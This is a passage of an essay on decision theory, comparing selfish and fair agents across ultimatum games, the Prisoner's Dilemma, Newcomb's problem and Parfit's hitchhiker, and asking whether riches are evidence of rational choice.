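The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons saw no way to compare two people's feelings, and Narens and Luce (1983) note that many later economists argued from similar principles. Lionel Robbins made this scepticism influential in the 1930s. He held that nobody can observe another person's satisfaction, so anyone who compares two people's satisfactions is making a value judgement. He told a story about a Brahmin who claimed to be ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy for this claim, but he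 didn't think science could refute it.

John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that such comparisons are factual, though difficult. We make them by imagining ourselves in someone else's position with that person's tastes. He thought that if we understood well enough how biology and upbringing make people's tastes differ, we could work out how satisfied we would be as the other person. To compare the two second movers, we would ask whether it is better to be a selfish agent with $1 or a fair agent with $3. But this assumes that the same psychological laws apply to both agents, which is more plausible for two people than for two computer programs.

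Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, considers the view that people's welfare consists in getting what they prefer. If we know only how each person ranks the possibilities, we can compare people who have their best or worst outcome, but not people in between. Hausman therefore thinks Robbins was right about rankings, though for the wrong reasons. If utilities also measure strength of preference, Hausman thinks the only way to compare them is the zero–one rule, which gives everyone's worst outcome a 0 and best outcome a 1. He considers this rule unfair and concludes that welfare must be something other than the satisfaction of preferences.

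The rule can give strange results in the ultimatum game, where a responder who gets nothing appears better off the more it would hate the worst outcome. If we apply the rule to the possible divisions of $10, a selfish responder who accepts $3 scores 0.3. A responder with an envy weight of 1 and no guilt has utilities from −10, when the proposer takes everything, to 10. If it refuses $3 and gets nothing, its utility is 0, so it scores 0.5. With an envy weight of 4, the same refusal scores 0.8.

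Weintraub, in a critical note also called *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that Hausman doesn't show that the zero–one rule is the only possible one. She also argues that if a theory of welfare must allow ethically acceptable comparisons, other plausible theories face the same problem. Even if some method of comparison works for people, the utilities in a game table don't provide it.

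### Money and survival as standards

We can compare how much money the agents earn, but money is the standard by which the selfish agent judges outcomes. So the table also shows how an agent with envy and guilt weights of 0.6 would value each agent's results.

| Situation | Selfish agent's money | Fair agent's money | Selfish agent's result by fair values | Fair agent's result by fair values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
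| Responds to an ultimatum over $10; proposer knows its values | $0 | $2.73 | −6 | 0 |
| Second mover; first mover knows its values | $1 | $3 | 1 | 3 |
| Second mover; first mover cooperates with everyone | $5 | $3 | 2 | 3 |
| Dictator with $10 | $10 | $5 | 4 | 5 |

The fair agent does better than the selfish agent by both agents' standards when the other player knows its values, so we don't have to decide which standard is right. When the other player treats everyone the same, each agent does better by its own standard.

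We should expect this disagreement whenever other players treat both types of agent the same way, because both then have the same options. If both also judge those options correctly, the selfish agent gets the most money available and the fair agent gets the outcome it values most. The fair agent can earn more than the selfish one only if other players treat them differently or the selfish agent misjudges its options, as Torsell's shortsighted learners did.

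We could instead count the descendants or imitators each type leaves. That would show which types will become common in a particular environment, but not which of them choose rationally, and neither agent has to care about the count. Huck and Oechssler's lone refuser could spread although refusing made it poorer, and McAvoy and colleagues' selfish learners could die out although none earned less than its fair-minded partner.

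### Whether either agent would change its values

We can avoid comparing two agents' utilities by asking one agent to judge both outcomes. For example, the title of Frank's 1987 paper asks whether a selfish person who could choose his utility function would want one with a conscience.

Suppose the selfish agent can take a pill that gives it envy and guilt weights of 0.6 before playing a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma as the second mover. The first mover, who is selfish, learns the agent's values with probability *v*. Otherwise, the first mover treats the agent as a stranger, cooperating if more than a third of second movers are fair and defecting if fewer are.

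| First mover's treatment of strangers | Standard | Agent is selfish | Agent is fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | Money | 1 | 1 + 2*v* |
| Defects | Fair values | 1 | 1 + 2*v* |
| Cooperates | Money | 5 − 4*v* | 3 |
| Cooperates | Fair values | 2 − *v* | 3 |

If first movers defect against strangers, the selfish agent should take the pill if the first mover has any chance of finding out. If they cooperate with strangers, it should take the pill only if *v* is above one half. At *v* = 0.6, for example, it would earn an average of $2.60 by staying selfish and $3 by becoming fair, so it would pay up to 40 cents for the pill.

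Now suppose a fair agent can take a pill that makes it selfish, and judges the results by its present values. If first movers cooperate with strangers and never learn anyone's values, the pill would raise its earnings from $3 to $5. But it would get the $5 by leaving the other player with nothing, an outcome it currently values at 2, less than the 3 it gets from mutual cooperation, so it refuses. It also refuses in every other case, whatever the value of *v*, except that it is indifferent if first movers defect against strangers and never learn anyone's values.

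A fair agent can prefer to become selfish if other players reward selfishness. If first movers misread the signs and cooperated only with selfish second movers, a fair agent would get $1 by remaining fair. If it became selfish, it would take $5 and leave the other player with nothing. Because it values that outcome at 2 while it is still fair, it would take the pill that makes it selfish.

When *v* is above one half, both agents therefore prefer being fair to being selfish in this role. When *v* is below one half and first movers cooperate with strangers, each agent prefers to keep its own values, so their preferences give us no neutral reason to favor either set of values. A selfish agent deciding whether to become fair would also have to consider the other games it plays. If it expected to be a dictator often, for example, it could lose more from its new guilt than it gained in this role.

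An advantage of changing what an agent wants, rather than forcing it to act, is that the agent doesn't later want to undo the change. Arbital describes a causal agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem and pays $10 for a gunman who will shoot it if it takes both boxes. Once the predictor has left, the agent would pay another $10 to send the gunman away. But an agent that has taken the fairness pill doesn't want an antidote after the first mover cooperates, because it now prefers to cooperate in return.

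### Making oneself irrational

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit gives a more extreme example of such a pill. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that temporarily makes him thoroughly irrational, then begs the robber to go ahead. Since threats no longer influence the man, the robber has nothing to gain from carrying them out. Parfit concludes that the man was rational to take the drug but that his behaviour under its influence was still irrational. He therefore rejects Gauthier's view that acting on a disposition is rational whenever having that disposition is rational.

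The pill for fairness is different because it leaves the agent's reasoning intact. The agent now prefers $3 for each player to $5 for itself and nothing for the other, and it acts on that preference, which is consistent with causal decision theory.

Under some theories of rationality, what people want can also be irrational. According to the self-interest theory, which Parfit discusses, each person's supreme aim should be that their own life goes as well as possible. If money is all that is good for the second mover, this theory implies that it should take the pill, but that it then acts irrationally when it returns cooperation. Parfit doesn't think this refutes the theory, because a theory can consistently imply that people should become disposed to act irrationally if having that disposition is best for them.

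### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The debate over Newcomb's problem also concerns whether being better off is evidence of being rational. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* considers a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time. People who take one box average $900,000, while those who take both average $101,000. One-boxers ask two-boxers "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", treating the difference in winnings as evidence that taking both boxes is irrational.

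Allan Gibbard and William Harper replied in 1978 that if a good predictor rewards people for predicted irrationality, irrational people will be richly rewarded. Lewis agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, writing that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He argued that the box is usually already empty when two-boxers choose, so they never had a choice about whether to get the million.

Wells illustrates this reply in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* with a case in which an observer puts $1 million in the closed box if the agent has blue eyes. A blue-eyed agent who takes only the closed box ends up richer than a green-eyed agent who takes both boxes, but nobody would infer that leaving the other $1,000 behind was wise. Wells argues that if Newcomb's predictor relies on a brain scan, it likewise rewards people for a property of their brains.

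Wells still thinks that riches can be evidence of rationality when everyone has the same opportunities. In one of his examples, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. On average, someone who takes the box for free gains $1,000 and someone who insists on paying $3,000 for it loses $2,000, a difference that comes entirely from their choices.

Lewis thought the dispute over Newcomb's problem was a standoff. Two-boxers would like everyone to agree that a predictor can reward irrational choices, whatever the correct theory of rationality is. But if a predictor announces that it will richly reward a particular choice, making that choice becomes strong evidence of riches, so the choice is rational for an evidential agent. The predictor can therefore reward evidentially irrational choices only by surprise, and one-boxers can consistently reject the two-boxers'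 excuse that the predictor rewards irrationality.

Later critics have tried to use the taunt against evidential theory. In another of Wells's cases, the agent can look at a light before deciding whether to pay for the box, which contains either a cheque or a bill. The light gives some information about both the box's contents and a predictor's forecast of the agent's choice. An evidential agent expects that if it looked, it would pay $3,000 for the box whatever it saw. It therefore pays $2,000 to avoid looking and then takes the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. A causal agent looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. A fair coin determines the box's contents in both cases, so Wells considers the agents' opportunities equal. Arif Ahmed replied that their situations aren't equivalent, because each agent knows which theory it will follow later.

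*Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) tries to answer this objection with a game in which a demon must guess the result of a coin toss that only the agent has seen. The agent publicly chooses Up or Down, and the demon has already predicted its strategy for each result. An evidential agent chooses Up after heads and Down after tails, so the demon can work out the result, and the agent averages 42. An agent following Gallow's version of causal theory always chooses Up, so the demon has to guess at random, and the agent averages 127.

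Weatherson doesn't conclude that causal theory is better. The causal agent's lead depends on a prize of 400, which it wins when the coin lands heads and the demon guesses tails. If that prize were below 60, the evidential agent would average more. But the two agents act differently only after tails, when neither can win the prize. The size of the prize therefore changes which agent is richer without giving either a reason to act differently. Weatherson thinks arguments from riches prove too much, since for almost any two theories there is a case where one does better than the other.

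Others still think causal theory's losses count against it. Ahmed and Price, in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* (2012), defend the taunt against an earlier counterexample, which they consider subtly incoherent. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021), present two situations in which a causal agent voluntarily gives up money. In one, the agent makes a single choice that it can expect to lose money on.

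### Whether the causal answer applies to fairness

A fair second mover who earns $3 might ask a selfish one who earns $1 the same question. The selfish agent can reply, as a two-boxer does, that it never earns less than the fair agent when both have the same opportunity.

| Agent | Opportunity available | Opportunity not available |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxer | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
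| Fair second mover | $3 | $1 |
| Selfish second mover | $5 | $1 |

The opportunity is the million in Newcomb's problem and the first mover's cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The fair agent earns more only because it gets this opportunity more often. The first mover rewards a type of agent, so as far as money is concerned, the causal answer applies just as well to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The selfish agent can't complain that riches go to the irrational, because the fair agent also follows causal decision theory and chooses correctly by its own values. The one-boxer in Gallow's dialogue says that comparing riches is fair only between people with the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. A fair agent and a selfish one have different desires, so by this test we can't use their earnings to decide which is more rational.

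Arbital objects that the causal answer sounds less convincing when the person handing out rewards isn't being arbitrary. The first mover has an ordinary selfish reason to care about guilt, because it predicts what the second mover will do, whereas Wells's observer has no such reason to care about eye colour. Agents are therefore more likely to meet such situations, which is a good reason to want the rewarded disposition beforehand. But the first mover has already acted by the time the second mover chooses, however sensible the first mover's reasons were.

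The causal answer doesn't apply to every selfish agent that earns less. Torsell's selfish learners earned less because of the demands they made, not because their partners treated a selfish type differently. Their lower earnings are evidence of bad choices, as they are for someone who pays $3,000 for a box they could have had for free.

Schwarz also asks what sort of agent an engineer should build to score the most utility over its lifetime. He would make his causal agent care about others, and make it vengeful so that blackmailers would leave it alone. But if the engineer can also choose what the agent wants, "the most utility" is no longer a clear target, because an agent delighted with a single cent would be very easy to satisfy. The engineer needs a fixed standard, such as the money the agent brings its owner, and the choice of standard could change which agent does best.

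### Parfit's hitchhiker

In some cases, it is hard to tell whether an agent succeeds because of its values or its reasoning. *Reasons and Persons* also contains the best-known example. A driver whose car has broken down in a desert asks a passing motorist to drive him home and promises a reward when they arrive. He never does what will be worse for him, and his blush or tone of voice always reveals a lie. The motorist can tell that he won't pay and leaves him stranded.

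In Arbital's version, the price is $1,000 and the traveller values his life at $1 million. A selfish causal agent wouldn't pay after reaching town, since paying could no longer affect the rescue, so a driver who judges character well leaves it behind. A selfish logical agent pays because having a policy of paying gets it rescued. An honest causal agent also pays if breaking its word bothers it more than losing $1,000.

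The motorist only has to be slightly better than chance at recognizing payers. Suppose he mistakes payers for non-payers, and non-payers for payers, with probability *e*. A policy of paying is worth 999,000(1 − *e*) dollars and a policy of not paying is worth 1,000,000*e* dollars, so paying is better if *e* is below about 49.97 per cent. The threshold is this close to 50 per cent because the payment is small compared with the value of being rescued.

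*Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, a LessWrong post, lowers the price to one cent and replaces the motorist with a perfect predictor. It compares two explanations of why the survivor pays. The survivor might value the predictor's getting the cent more than keeping it, or might be selfish but use one of the decision theories that get people rescued. The post calls these explanations observationally equivalent but prefers the second because it doesn't assume that the survivor cares about the predictor. It explains parents' care for their children in the same way, and suggests that natural selection works like the predictor, since both filter out people who wouldn't act against their narrow interests in such cases.

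The first commenter preferred the opposite explanation, that natural selection left people with ordinary decision theory but adjusted their utility functions and body language. The traveller promises to pay, the motorist judges from the traveller's body language that he is probably sincere, and the traveller pays because he would feel worse if he broke the promise. The commenter therefore thought that human morality didn't require a new decision theory, though AI systems might.

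The post's preference for fewer assumptions doesn't settle this. Its explanation avoids an assumption about what the survivor wants, but it needs a more unusual account of how the survivor chooses. The commenter's explanation also uses motives that people report having. If both survivors pay in the same circumstances, motorists will rescue them equally often, and they will end up with the same amount of money. Their earnings could differ only if somebody rewarded the motive as well as the act. Arbital's example is a predictor that rewards one-boxers only if they chose one box because it came first alphabetically, which would rig the contest.

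### Telling values from reasoning

The two explanations are equivalent only in the hitchhiker's situation. In others, agents with different motives should behave differently. For example, when a proposer who can predict the responder offers $3 out of $10, a causal responder with an envy weight of 1 and a guilt weight of 0.6 always refuses, while a selfish logical responder that follows Yudkowsky's rule for refusing unfair offers refuses about 29 per cent of the time.

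A simple test is to replace the proposer with a machine that offers everyone $3, and to tell the responder so. The logical agent then accepts, because no policy could get it a better offer, while the envious agent still refuses. A person who refuses only human offers, however, may be following a policy or may be angry at the proposer, and Blount's experiment with computer proposals fits either explanation.

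A game in which the other player can't respond also helps, as long as nobody is predicting the choice. In the dictator game, the agent with guilt gives away half and the selfish logical agent keeps everything. Testing for envy requires a different game, because a dictator who keeps everything is never behind. We could secretly let a player who is behind by at least $2 pay $1 to destroy $3 of the other player's money. This narrows the gap by $2, so anyone with an envy weight above one half would pay, and a selfish agent of either kind would not.

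The experimenter can also change the stakes. Suppose the proposer now gets $2 if the responder refuses, while the responder still gets nothing. An envious responder gets a utility of −1 from accepting $3. It used to refuse, because refusing gave it 0, but refusing now leaves it $2 behind the proposer, for a utility of −2, so it accepts. If the logical responder still considers $5 fair, the limit on its probability of accepting falls from 71 per cent to (5 − 2)/(7 − 2), or 60 per cent. But if it now considers $4 fair because the proposer has a better alternative, the limit rises to 80 per cent. The experimenter would therefore have to find out first what the responder considers fair.

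In the hitchhiker problem, we can raise the price. A causal traveller who minds breaking a promise as much as losing $10,000 will pay $1,000 but not $100,000, so a perfect judge of character who asked for $100,000 would leave him in the desert. A selfish logical traveller would pay either amount, since he values his life at $1 million. If the motorist were wrong 40 per cent of the time, the logical traveller would still pay $100,000 but not $500,000, because at that price paying is the better policy only if the motorist is wrong less than a third of the time. A traveller who paid out of honesty alone would ignore the motorist's accuracy once he was in town.
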